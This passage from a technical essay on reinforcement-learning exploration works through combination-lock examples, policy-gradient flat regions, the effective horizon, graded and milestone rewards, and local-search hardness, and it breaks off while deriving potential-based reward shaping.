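The result assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that rewards are never negative, and that their sum over an episode is at most 1. It also assumes that an action in a given state has the same probabilities of leading to each next state at every step. Under these conditions, if a robot moves among 100 positions, extending its episodes from 1,000 to 2,000 moves raises the bound by less than a third.

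A combination lock does not benefit in the same way. The right action can differ from step to step, so each additional step adds a state the agent has to learn about, and S grows with H. Because the bound grows roughly as S⁵A⁴, it is again polynomial in the horizon for the lock.

### When the exponential cost returns

Seeing states helps only if they tell the agent something about its progress. Suppose the lock shows whether all actions so far were right, but only after every m steps. The agent then has to guess each block of m actions as a whole. A block has A^m possible sequences, so the agent makes (A^m − 1)/2 wrong guesses per block on average. With H/m blocks, the average number of episodes is

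1 + (H/m)(A^m − 1)/2.

For the 20-step lock this gives:

| Steps between signals | Average number of episodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 38.5 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 524,288.5 |

The first row is the visible lock and the last is the blind lock. The number of episodes needed to open the lock grows exponentially with the delay between signals. If the delay stays fixed, the number grows only in proportion to the length of the lock.

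Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, proved a general result of this kind for tasks in which the agent can't see the state directly. They assume that the observations over m consecutive steps contain enough information to distinguish any two mixtures of hidden states that have no state in common. For a fixed m, the number of episodes needed can then be polynomial in the size of the problem, but it grows exponentially with m. No algorithm can avoid this growth in general, because for every m there are tasks with A actions that require on the order of A^(m−1) episodes.

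The observations can also be weak without being delayed. An indicator light that is only slightly more likely to be green when the agent is on the right path gives some information in every episode, but the agent has to see it many times. Liu and colleagues measure the strength of the observations by α and show that the required number of episodes is polynomial in 1/α. Their algorithm is again optimistic: it keeps all models that fit the data almost as well as the best one, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, and follows that model's best policy.

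Full visibility doesn't help if every history leads to a different state. Suppose the 20-step lock is a tree in which each junction has two branches and no two paths meet. It has 1,048,576 endpoints, and only one gives a reward. The agent always knows where it is, but nothing about a junction shows whether it lies on the rewarded path. An exploration bonus would send the agent to a new endpoint each episode, so it would need 524,288.5 episodes on average, as in the blind lock. A bound that is polynomial in the number of states is no use here because that number is exponential in H.

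### Images that never repeat

A robot's camera may never record the same image twice, even when the robot returns to the same place. Theorists model this as a *Block MDP*, in which a small number of hidden states produce a vast number of observations, and each observation comes from only one state. An agent that knew which state each image came from could treat the task as a small problem with visible states.

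Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied a lock of this type. The agent either is still on the right path or has left it, but each of these states can produce exponentially many images. Since the agent nearly always sees something new, it cannot tell when it has made a mistake. If it has only a list of candidate policies to choose from, it needs exponentially many episodes in the worst case, even with some forms of reset. In a similar construction, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 2^(H+2) possible observations per step, or about 4.2 million for a 20-step lock.

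The amount of experience needed for exploration becomes polynomial again if the agent has a set of candidate *decoders*, rules that assign each image to a hidden state, and one of them is correct. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, explain that it then grows polynomially with the number of hidden states, the number of actions and the logarithm of the number of decoders. It does not depend on the number of possible images. A million candidate decoders contribute a factor of only about 14, or a power of 14.

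*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an algorithm called HOMER achieves this. HOMER learns a decoder by contrasting observations while exploring to reach all the hidden states. A good decoder reduces the problem to one with a small table of states. But decoder errors can interfere with exploration, because the agent may attribute experience from one state to another.

Learning can be computationally infeasible even when it requires few episodes. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) notes that learning in Block MDPs is typically intractable because it includes hard supervised learning problems. Theorists therefore ask which prediction problems an agent must be able to solve to explore efficiently.

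For Block MDPs, Rohatgi and Foster found that, under a mild condition, the ability to predict an outcome from a pair of observations is necessary and sufficient for efficient exploration. An agent can use such predictions to learn which observations tend to follow which. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, predicting an outcome, such as future reward, from a single observation is not enough for efficient exploration with some sets of decoders.

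## What standard learning algorithms do before the first reward

Optimistic methods can open the visible lock in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with its length. The most common algorithms in practice instead explore by adding randomness to their current policy, which is little better than guessing until the first reward. On the visible lock, they need about as many episodes as a random guesser needs on the blind one.

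### Q-learning with occasional random actions

Q-learning usually explores with the *epsilon-greedy* rule. At each step, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest value in its table. The appendix of *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* analyzes this rule on a combination lock whose states the agent can see, with all values starting at zero. As in Koenig's analysis, no value changes before the first success, so the table stays the same whether the agent made its first mistake at step 1 or at step 20.

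While all values are equal, the agent's behaviour depends on how the program breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, the agent chooses each action with equal probability and needs 1,048,576 episodes on average. If it always picks the first action in the list, which is left, an agent with ε = 0.1 goes left 95% of the time. It then needs about 1.7 × 10^13 episodes to find a key with ten lefts and ten rights, compared with 11 for the systematic agent of the previous section.

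The first success changes only one value. The update for step 19 happens before the agent receives the reward, when the values at step 20 are still zero, so only the last action gains value. The agent then has to reach step 20 again, by 19 lucky choices, before the right action at step 19 gains value. After that it needs 18 lucky choices, then 17, and so on. With random tie-breaking, the expected number of episodes until all 20 right actions have a positive value is

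2^20 + 2^19 + … + 2 = 2,097,150.

Passing the credit back to the first step takes as long as the original search. An agent that stored the successful episode and updated its values in reverse order would avoid this second delay, but it would still need the original search.

The problem is the exploration rule, not Q-learning itself. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* proves that Q-learning needs only polynomially many episodes with optimistic starting values and a bonus for rarely tried actions. The learning rate also matters. After t visits, the algorithm gives the newest result a weight of (H + 1)/(H + t). A weight of 1/t would produce a plain average, in which the latest estimates count no more than the first ones, made when the agent knew almost nothing about later steps.

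### The policy gradient on the lock

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy in the direction that increases the expected return fastest. Suppose the agent has one parameter θ_h for each step of the lock and chooses the right action there with probability

p_h = 1/(1 + e^(−θ_h)),

independently of the other steps. All parameters start at zero, so each p_h is 1/2. The expected return J is the probability of getting every step right, p₁p₂…p_H. The derivative of p_h with respect to θ_h is p_h(1 − p_h), and therefore

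∂J/∂θ_h = J(1 − p_h).

For the 20-step lock, this is initially 2^(−21), or about 0.0000005. For an agent that is right 90% of the time at each step, it is about 0.012, or 25,000 times larger.

We can also work out how long the agent takes to leave the starting region if it knows the gradient exactly. By symmetry, all the p_h stay equal to a common value q. Gradient ascent in small steps with learning rate η then increases q at a rate of ηq^(H+1)(1 − q)², so the time it takes is

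t = (1/η) ∫ dq / (q^(H+1)(1 − q)²), starting from q = 1/2.

In a long lock, almost all of this time passes while q is close to 1/2 and (1 − q)² is close to 1/4. The integral is then about 4 × 2^H/H, which gives

t ≈ 2^(H+2)/H, in units of 1/η.

This is about 210,000 for the 20-step lock, and the full integral gives 237,000. Most of the improvement comes in the last 1% of that time. Halfway through, the agent's success probability has risen only from one in a million to about two in a million, and after 99% of the time it is still around 1 in 4,000.

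This calculation is generous to the agent, because nobody can compute the exact gradient without knowing the key. In fact, the signs of its 20 components would reveal the key immediately. A real agent estimates the gradient from its episodes. In REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, it multiplies the return of an episode by the derivative of the log-probability of the actions it took. If the return is zero, so is the estimate. A batch of 1,000 episodes of the 20-step lock has about a 0.1% chance of producing any gradient at all. Many methods first subtract the average reward of recent episodes, but before the first success that average is also zero. (The same thing happens in group-normalised training of language models, when every answer to a question is wrong.)

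When the agent succeeds, REINFORCE raises every parameter by η/2. With η = 1, one success raises the chance of another to about 1 in 13,000. With η = 0.01, one success raises that chance by only 5%, and the agent needs roughly 24 million episodes before success becomes common. A small learning rate keeps a lucky episode from changing the policy too much, but here it makes the search more than 20 times as long.

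### Flat regions far from the best policy

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result about exact gradients. They studied a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each, only one of which moves the agent towards the reward at the far end. The policy's parameters are its action probabilities, and the discount factor is H/(H + 1). If the right action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), while the policy's value is about H/8 below the best possible.

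The same bound holds for higher derivatives, up to an order of about H/(40 log 2H). Optimisation methods that use curvature to escape flat regions therefore don't help, because there is almost no curvature here. However, with natural logarithms, the theorem covers even the first derivative only when the chain has about 560 steps or more, and at that length the bound is already around 10^(−67). For shorter chains, the direct calculation above is more informative.

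A small gradient normally suggests that an algorithm has found a good policy. In the chain, the gradient is also small when the policy almost never visits the states that matter, so a method that stops when the gradient is small would stop at its initial policy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is a weakness of policy-gradient methods, not of learning algorithms in general. Algorithms that deliberately explore unfamiliar states, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the same chain with a polynomial amount of experience.

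Starting episodes in many different states makes the reward easier to reach, but it does not always make gradient ascent fast. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a task with at most three actions per state in which the number of updates needed is at least exponential in 1/(1 − γ), the time scale set by the discount factor. This holds even with exact gradients, an initial policy that chooses uniformly among the actions, and a starting state drawn uniformly from all states. The policy has to be learned at one state after another along a chain, and each state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it.

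The natural policy gradient avoids this problem if the agent can compute it exactly. It rescales the update to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's behaviour, which depends partly on how often the agent visits the state concerned. In the visible lock, the ordinary derivative for the last action is 2^(−21) at the start. The natural gradient divides this by the probability of reaching that state, 2^(−19), and by p(1 − p) = 1/4, which gives an update of size 1. The agent therefore learns the last action quickly and works back from there. But if it has to estimate the gradient from episodes, rescaling doesn't help until it first succeeds, because the estimate is zero until then.

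Neural networks behave similarly in simplified models. In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) analysed a single-layer network that makes a series of two-way choices and earns a reward only if every choice matches that of a second, fixed network. Unlike in the lock, the learner uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns about one choice also helps with the others. Its learning speed still contains the factor P^(H−1), where P is the probability of a right choice. In simulations, the reward stayed flat for a long time and then rose quickly, and the flat period was longer for longer episodes. A penalty for failure made the network start improving sooner, but a large penalty could leave it stuck with a poor policy.

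The same pattern appears when the agent has to hit a target instead of making discrete choices. The simplest case in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) is a policy with one adjustable number. The time to converge is logarithmic with a dense reward, but with a sparse reward it becomes exponentially long as the starting point moves away from the target, relative to the width of the rewarded region. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) finds that in D dimensions the time also grows exponentially with D.

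Rewards can arrive regularly without producing a useful gradient. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studies a simplified transformer on problems with many steps. The untrained model sometimes gets the final answer right by chance, but beyond a certain number of steps the gradient still shrinks exponentially, because the signal from the final answer spreads over exponentially many ways of working through the problem.

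### The effective horizon

These results make it surprising that deep reinforcement learning, which combines such algorithms with neural networks, works on as many tasks as it does. Its usual algorithms explore at random, and the worst-case theory predicts that they will fail on long tasks.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) argues that in many tasks, an agent that acts at random earns some reward, and earns more after a good action than after a bad one. The agent can then find good actions by comparing the results of random play.

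Their algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), does this directly:

1. From the start state, try each action m times, finishing every episode with random actions.
2. Average the returns for each action and permanently choose the one with the highest average.
3. Go to the next step and repeat, always replaying the actions already chosen.

A deeper version of GORP tries every sequence of the next k actions and keeps the first action of the best one. Over a whole task, GORP plays H × A^k × m episodes, which equals H × A^(k + log_A m). The exponent k + log_A m therefore replaces the horizon H in the worst-case count of A^H sequences. The *effective horizon* is the smallest value of this exponent at which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

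For the 20-step lock, the effective horizon is about 19. After a right first action, random play succeeds once in 524,288 episodes on average, so GORP needs hundreds of thousands of attempts per action to distinguish the right action from the wrong one. If the agent instead earns 1 for every right action, about 20 attempts per action are enough, the effective horizon is around 5, and GORP needs about 800 episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that delaying these rewards until the end of the episode makes no difference, because GORP only compares total returns. A terminal reward therefore need not be hard to learn from, as long as it distinguishes better failures from worse ones.

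GORP sometimes needs to look more than one action ahead. Suppose going left gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the episode, while going right leads to a five-step lock with a reward of 1. After going right, random play averages a reward of 1/32, so GORP with k = 1 chooses left. With k = 3, it also tries every combination of the next two actions. After the best combination, random play has to get only the last three steps right and averages 1/8. This is more than 0.1, so GORP goes right.

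### How well it predicts real performance

To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games, and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. They limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and listed every state of every task, so they could calculate the optimal policy and the random policy's values exactly.

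In 104 of the 155 tasks, always choosing the action with the highest value under random play is optimal. Within five million steps per task, PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 tasks but in only 15 of the other 51.

They then compared several theoretical bounds with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed. The table shows rank correlations over the tasks the algorithm solved. The typical error is the median factor by which the bound differs from the measured number.

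| Basis of the prediction | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 5.5 × 10^10 |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| How far ahead the agent must consider rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
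| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

The effective horizon ranks tasks by difficulty about as well as the results of PPO and DQN, two deep learning algorithms, predict each other (their correlation is 0.77). It is much less reliable for estimating how many training steps an algorithm needs. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case bound is about 10^25 training steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the bound to about 180 million, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

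It also predicts with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm will solve a task within five million steps. PPO solved 61% of the tasks and DQN solved 75%, so this is a clear improvement over always predicting success for PPO, but a smaller one for DQN.

The evidence is weaker on whether the effective horizon predicts the benefit of changing the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the optimal policy. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in the number of steps was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the bound based on how far ahead the agent must consider rewards had a higher correlation, 0.70. The effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Predicting no change would have been off by factors of 1.3 and 1.9.

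In 82 of the BRIDGE tasks, they also gave PPO an initial policy trained on human play or on a similar task. To predict the effect, they replaced the random actions in GORP with this policy. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.57, but the typical error was 2.7, larger than the 2.2 from predicting no change. They call the predictions for both techniques accurate, which seems too strong. The effective horizon gives some indication of where shaping or a better initial policy will help most, but not of how much it will help.

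The measure also cannot be calculated exactly for most tasks of practical interest, because that requires a complete table of the task. It ignores generalisation between similar states as well. As a rough check on longer tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues ran GORP on seven full-length Atari games. It did better than both PPO and DQN in two games, and better than one of them in another three.

### Extensions to chance and to language models

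GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which is of little use when the same action can have different results. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SQIRL, which replaces GORP's averages with a neural network that predicts the return of random play from the current state and action. The paper tests SQIRL on versions of the BRIDGE tasks in which the environment repeats the previous action 25% of the time.

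In more than half of these tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. This supports the view that deep reinforcement learning often succeeds because random play is already informative. PPO's lead over SQIRL suggests that this is only part of the explanation, although SQIRL was also limited to lookaheads of at most five steps.

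In some tasks, always choosing the action with the highest value under random play is optimal. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves this for deterministic tasks in which no two action sequences lead to the same state and the only reward is a fixed amount for success at the end. In these tasks, an action's value under random play is proportional to the probability that random play succeeds after it. If success is still possible, at least one action has a positive value, so choosing the action with the highest value never leads to a dead end. Writing a solution one word or symbol at a time has this structure, and the paper uses the result to design a training method for language models.

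The theorem assumes that the agent already has the exact values. A 20-step lock structured as a tree satisfies all the theorem's conditions, and the right first action has a value of 1/524,288, compared with zero for the wrong one. But an agent that explores at random has to succeed at least once before it can detect that difference. He et al. start with a language model pretrained on large amounts of text instead of random play.

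## Rewards that grade partial progress

A terminal reward can distinguish one failure from another. In the blind lock, if the key stays the same, the best search takes about half a million episodes or about a dozen, depending only on how the reward at the end of each episode is calculated.

### Three rewards for the same key

The first reward is the sparse terminal reward, which is 1 if every action was right and 0 otherwise. The second is the number of right actions before the first wrong one, which theorists call *LeadingOnes*. The third, *OneMax*, is the total number of right actions. If the agent's only mistakes in a 20-step episode are at steps 4 and 9, it receives 0 under the first reward, 3 under the second and 18 under the third.

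The table compares them for a lock with n steps and two actions per step. The local search starts with a random sequence, changes one randomly chosen action per episode, and keeps the new sequence unless its reward is lower.

| Reward at the end | Best method | 20 steps | Local search | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 2^(n−1) + 1/2 | 524,288.5 | about 2^n | 1.11 million |
| Length of the correct prefix | about n/2 | 11 | order n² | 201 |
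| Number of right actions | order n/log n | under 12 | order n log n | 59 |

The first row repeats the earlier results for a search in which the agent learns nothing from failures. In the other two rows, the agent learns much more from a failure. A random first episode gives it, on average, 0.00002 bits of information under the all-or-nothing reward, 2 bits under the prefix reward and 3.2 bits under the count.

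### The length of the correct prefix

If the prefix reward is 7, the first seven actions were right and the eighth was wrong. With two actions per step, the agent now knows the first eight right actions, so it plays those in the next episode and guesses the rest. This is the same search as in the visible lock, so it again takes 1 + n/2 episodes on average, or 11 for 20 steps.

In both cases, the agent learns where it made its first mistake but nothing about the later steps. With the prefix reward, it learns this only at the end of the episode, but it couldn't have used the information earlier. Droste and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can beat n/2 by more than a lower-order term.

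Local search needs far more episodes because it doesn't record which actions it has settled. To improve, it has to change the first wrong action, which it picks with probability 1/n, so each improvement takes n episodes on average. About half of the actions need changing, since the others are already right by chance when the search reaches them, so the total is about n²/2 episodes.

Choosing more cleverly which action to change does not always reduce the number of episodes needed. In *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes*, Doerr and Lengler (2016) studied a harder version in which the agent doesn't know the order in which the positions count. They proved that any method that keeps only its best sequence so far needs on the order of n² episodes, whatever rule it uses to change that sequence.

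An agent with more memory can use binary search, changing half of the positions it hasn't yet settled. If the reward rises, the position it is looking for is in that half, and otherwise in the other half. This takes about log₂ n episodes per position, or roughly 60 in total for 20 positions. The best possible method needs on the order of n log log n episodes in total.

### The number of right actions

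When the reward is the number of correct actions, the agent can test each action separately. It plays any sequence and then changes one action at a time. If the reward rises by 1, the new action is correct, and if it falls by 1, the old one was. After 19 such tests, the agent can work out the last action from the first episode's reward, so it opens the lock by the 21st episode.

An agent can do better by testing many actions at once. *Faster Black-Box Algorithms Through Higher Arity Operators* (Doerr, Kötzing and colleagues, 2010) analyses a method that plays about 2n/log₂ n random sequences and then picks one that fits all the rewards so far. If a wrong candidate differs from the key in d places, a random sequence earns the same reward under both only if it agrees with the key in exactly half of those places. This is impossible for odd d and has probability about √(2/(πd)) for even d. The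 probability that a wrong candidate fits all the rewards therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of random sequences.

After ten random episodes in the 20-step lock, an average of only 1.3 wrong candidates still fit. An agent that tries the remaining candidates in turn needs fewer than 12 episodes in total on average. The prefix reward works at least as well at this length, but it does worse by comparison as the lock gets longer. At 1,000 steps, about 210 random episodes are enough, while the prefix reward requires about 501.

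Doerr and Lengler (2015), in *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions*, credit the faster strategy to a 1963 paper by Erdős and Rényi. In 2001, Droste and colleagues incorrectly conjectured that the smallest possible number of trials was proportional to n. The problem is equivalent to Mastermind with two colours and closely related to finding false coins by weighing.

Local search is slower because it keeps changing actions that are already right. If d of the n actions are wrong, it picks one of them with probability d/n, so the next improvement takes n/d episodes on average, and the last one takes n. From a random start, these waiting times add up to a total of order n log n, or about 59 episodes for 20 steps.

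If each correct action has a different weight, the total reward from one episode can reveal the whole key. Suppose the right action at the last step earns 1 point, the one before it 2, then 4, 8 and so on. The total, written in binary, shows which actions were right, so the agent opens the lock by its second episode. Local search can't use this information because it only checks whether the reward went up or down.

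Graded rewards also help the policy-gradient methods of the previous section. For a policy that chooses each action by coin toss, the gradient of the all-or-nothing reward is 2^(−21) for every step. If the reward is the number of right actions, the gradient is 1/4 for every step, so the agent learns all the actions at once. With the prefix reward, the gradient is about 1/2 for the first step and roughly halves with each later step, down to 2^(−21) for the last. The agent therefore learns the early actions first, and the gradient for the later ones grows as the early ones become reliable.

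### Milestones

To reward an agent for each right action, the designer must already know the solution. Designers can often more easily recognise a few points along the way to reward, such as picking up a key or reaching a certain room. The process rewards discussed later for language models apply a similar idea to the steps of a written solution.

Suppose a lock has K evenly spaced milestones, the last of which is the goal. Each milestone ends a block of H/K actions, and the agent earns a point there only if every action so far was right. The agent replays the blocks it has solved, then tries each possible sequence for the next block at most once.

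This is the earlier lock with delayed progress signals, with H/K steps between signals. Written in terms of K, the expected number of episodes is

K(A^(H/K) + 1)/2 − (K − 1).

Subtracting K − 1 avoids double-counting the episodes in which the agent solves one block and makes its first try at the next. For the 20-step lock, the table also shows results for an agent that replays solved blocks but guesses at random, with repeats, in the next block.

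| Milestones (K) | Actions per block | Without repeats | With repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 524,288.5 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| 4 | 5 | 63 | 125 |
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 31 |
| 20 | 1 | 11 | 21 |

A single milestone halfway through the sequence reduces the search by a factor of 512, whereas going from 10 milestones to 20 saves only five episodes. Spacing matters a great deal, because the longest block of steps accounts for most of the episodes. If the single milestone comes after five steps instead of ten, the average rises from 1,024 episodes to 16,400.

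The formula assumes that every key is equally likely, that the agent knows where the blocks begin and end, and that the same actions always have the same results. It also assumes that each milestone lies on the way to the goal and that the agent can reach it in only one way. The agent must also replay the actions that reached earlier milestones. If it keeps choosing all 20 actions at random, it still needs 1,048,576 episodes on average, however many milestones it passes.

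A general search method saves less than the formula suggests, but still a great deal. In *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998) tested a genetic algorithm on the Royal Staircase, a problem in which a bit string's score rises by one for each consecutive correct block. The algorithm keeps a population of strings, copies the better ones more often and flips each bit with a small probability.

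With eight blocks of eight bits, the algorithm needed about 500,000 evaluations on average, compared with 1,021 from the formula and about 9 × 10^18 for the best search without milestones. With four blocks of ten bits, it needed about 200,000, compared with 2,047 from the formula. The algorithm has no information about which bits belong to the next block, and its random changes often damage blocks it has already solved. Its best score typically stayed the same for a long time and then jumped. The number of evaluations also varied widely between runs.

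Rewarding milestones can speed up reinforcement learning even when exploration isn't the problem. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) studies value iteration, which computes the values of all states from a known model of the environment. Starting from values of zero, each round of updates carries information about a reward back by one step. In one of the paper's mazes, the goal is eight steps from the start, so computing a policy that reaches it takes eight rounds. With two milestones on the only route, three rounds are enough, because the longest distance between rewards is three steps.

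This saving is only proportional to the distance, since the algorithm already knows where every action leads and doesn't have to search for the reward. When several routes have different milestones, an agent that always heads for the nearest milestone may reach the goal with little computation but take a longer route than necessary.

Zhai and colleagues also trained a Q-learning agent to play a small version of Pacman. The agent received 10 points for winning by eating all the food, and −10 if a ghost caught it first. After 1,000 training episodes, it won 0.6% of its games. With an extra point for each piece of food, it won 78%, and with ten extra points per piece, it won 94%. After 2,500 episodes, all three versions won between 96% and 98%, so the food rewards mainly made learning faster.

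The agent can eat each piece of food only once, which fits the theory's assumption that each milestone can be reached only once. When the agent also received a point for every move it survived, it won only 13% of its games after 2,500 episodes, because it concentrated on dodging the ghost.

### Learning as a source of partial credit

Hinton and Nowlan showed that a search can get graded feedback even when success is all or nothing. In their 1987 simulation, each organism has 20 genes that determine the connections in a neural network, and only one configuration of the network is useful. Each gene has one of three forms, or alleles. A 1 fixes the connection correctly, a 0 fixes it wrongly, and a question mark leaves it open. During its lifetime, the organism repeatedly sets its open connections at random and stops if it finds the right configuration.

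*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) gives the full details. There are 1,000 organisms, and each has up to 1,000 learning trials. At the start, half of the alleles are question marks, a quarter are 1s and a quarter are 0s. An organism that succeeds with t trials left has fitness 1 + 19t/1,000, and one that never succeeds has fitness 1. Fitter organisms have more offspring, which inherit a mixture of their parents' genes but nothing their parents learned.

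Without learning, only an organism with every gene right has higher fitness than the rest. With learning, an organism that has no wrong genes but k question marks succeeds in any one trial with probability 2^(−k). The fitness formula gives it an expected fitness of 1.01 with 20 question marks, 1.3 with 15, 7.9 with 10 and 19.4 with 5. Selection therefore favours organisms with more of the right genes fixed. Only about three organisms in the first generation have no wrong genes, but this is enough for selection to work on.

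Hinton and Nowlan compare learning to a helper who tells someone searching for a needle in a haystack when they are close. They stress that the search needs no other help, so nobody has to specify which genes are right.

In their simulation, the wrong alleles soon disappeared. *How to Shift Bias* gives the average fitness after 50 generations as about 11.6, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning. But many question marks remained, about 45% of the genes according to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024). The fitness slope is nearly flat at the top because an organism with only a few open connections finds the right settings almost at once and gains little from fixing them.

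In reinforcement learning terms, a genotype is a policy that chooses by coin toss wherever it has a question mark. A single episode still shows only success or failure, but the success rate over many episodes shows how close the policy is to the key. Measuring that rate takes many trials. The population can use up to a million learning trials per generation, about as many as a random guesser needs to find the key once. Learning here reduces the number of organisms needed, but not the number of guesses. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a learning trial takes much less time and energy than producing an organism.

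Santos and colleagues dispute that learning was necessary. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem, and argued that even if a perfect organism appeared, mating would break up its combination of genes. Santos and colleagues calculated that such an organism would leave slightly more than one perfect offspring on average, so its genes could spread. In their own simulations without learning, the right genotype took over a population of 1,000 within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. With about 10,000 organisms, it almost always took over eventually.

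They also found that the benefit of learning depends heavily on the numbers in the original simulation. At the start, an organism has ten question marks on average, which give 1,024 combinations to try in 1,000 trials. With 30 genes and the same number of trials, even a very large population would take more than 1,000 generations. Almost no organism succeeds in that case, so the slope is too shallow near the bottom, where the search begins.

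Cooperation can also reward partial progress. Houghton put organisms into random groups of four and counted a group as successful if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the right form. The average number of right genes rose quickly to about 16 and then much more slowly. If each gene is right with probability 0.8, a group already succeeds 97% of the time, so further improvement adds little.

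### When the slope is too long

A reward can be hard to maximise even if it is *unimodal*, meaning that every sequence except the best can be improved by changing a single action. A local search on such a reward never gets stuck on a false peak. In 1992, Mühlenbein conjectured that the (1+1) EA, the simple evolutionary algorithm described earlier, needs on the order of n log n steps on every unimodal function. Rudolph designed LeadingOnes as a counterexample, on which the algorithm needs on the order of n² steps.

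Droste and colleagues proved that the worst case is exponential, using a hidden path through the space of n-bit strings. The path starts at the string of all ones and flips one randomly chosen bit at each of its 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, where ε is a small positive constant. The reward increases along the path. Everywhere else it is lower and increases with the number of ones, so a climber that starts elsewhere reaches the path and then has to follow it to the end.

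A cleverer method cannot skip ahead, because the path is random. After about n steps, the path is far from where it was, and the known part hardly helps predict its position, so a guess at a point further along is right with only exponentially small probability. The proof gives the algorithm the next n points of the path after each query. Even with this help, any method needs at least 2^(n^(1−δ)) queries on average in the worst case, for any fixed δ > 0 and large enough n.

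*Spectral Lower Bounds for Local Search* (Brânzei and Recker, 2024) traces the problem back to David Aldous, who in 1983 used a random walk to prove a lower bound of nearly 2^(n/2) queries. Zhang later established, in *New upper and lower bounds for randomized and quantum Local Search*, that the minimum number of queries is of order √n × 2^(n/2).

The agent can achieve this with a simple method: try many random sequences, then climb from the best one. If it starts with 4,580 random sequences for the 20-step lock, on average about 229 of the 1,048,576 sequences are better than the best of these, so the climb has at most about 229 steps. Each step takes up to 20 episodes, one for each action the agent could change. For any unimodal reward, the total is at most about 9,200 episodes on average, far fewer than 524,288.5. For a 60-step lock, however, the same method could take about 17 billion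 episodes.

Local search may miss a short uphill path even when one exists. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) describes single-peaked functions on which every starting point has an uphill path to the peak of fewer than n steps, but a climber that picks its improvements at random is expected to take a number of steps exponential in n^(1/3).

For other functions, every climb from a certain starting point is exponentially long. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs such a function as a sum of terms that each involve at most three bits. The terms connect the bits in a chain of small groups. An algorithm that knew the terms could find the best string efficiently by working along the chain, but a method that only moves to better neighbouring strings cannot do so from that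 starting point.

Climbs are short if the right choice for each action does not depend on the others. For example, if the reward is the number of right actions in a sequence of n, a climb takes at most n improvements. Climbs can also stay short when some actions depend on each other. Kaznatcheev and Volgering cite a proof that if the reward is a sum of terms that each involve one or two actions, and the pairs form a tree, no climb takes more than n(n + 1)/2 improvements, which is 210 for 20 actions.

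## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In the previous section, a point for every move survived taught the Pacman agent to dodge the ghost instead of finishing the game. A designer who adds rewards can therefore change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a class of added rewards that avoids this risk. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus the shaping reward

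F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and a penalty for moving back, so it can't gain extra reward by repeatedly returning to the same state.

### Why every policy's return shifts by the same amount

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γ^(T−1)(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))).

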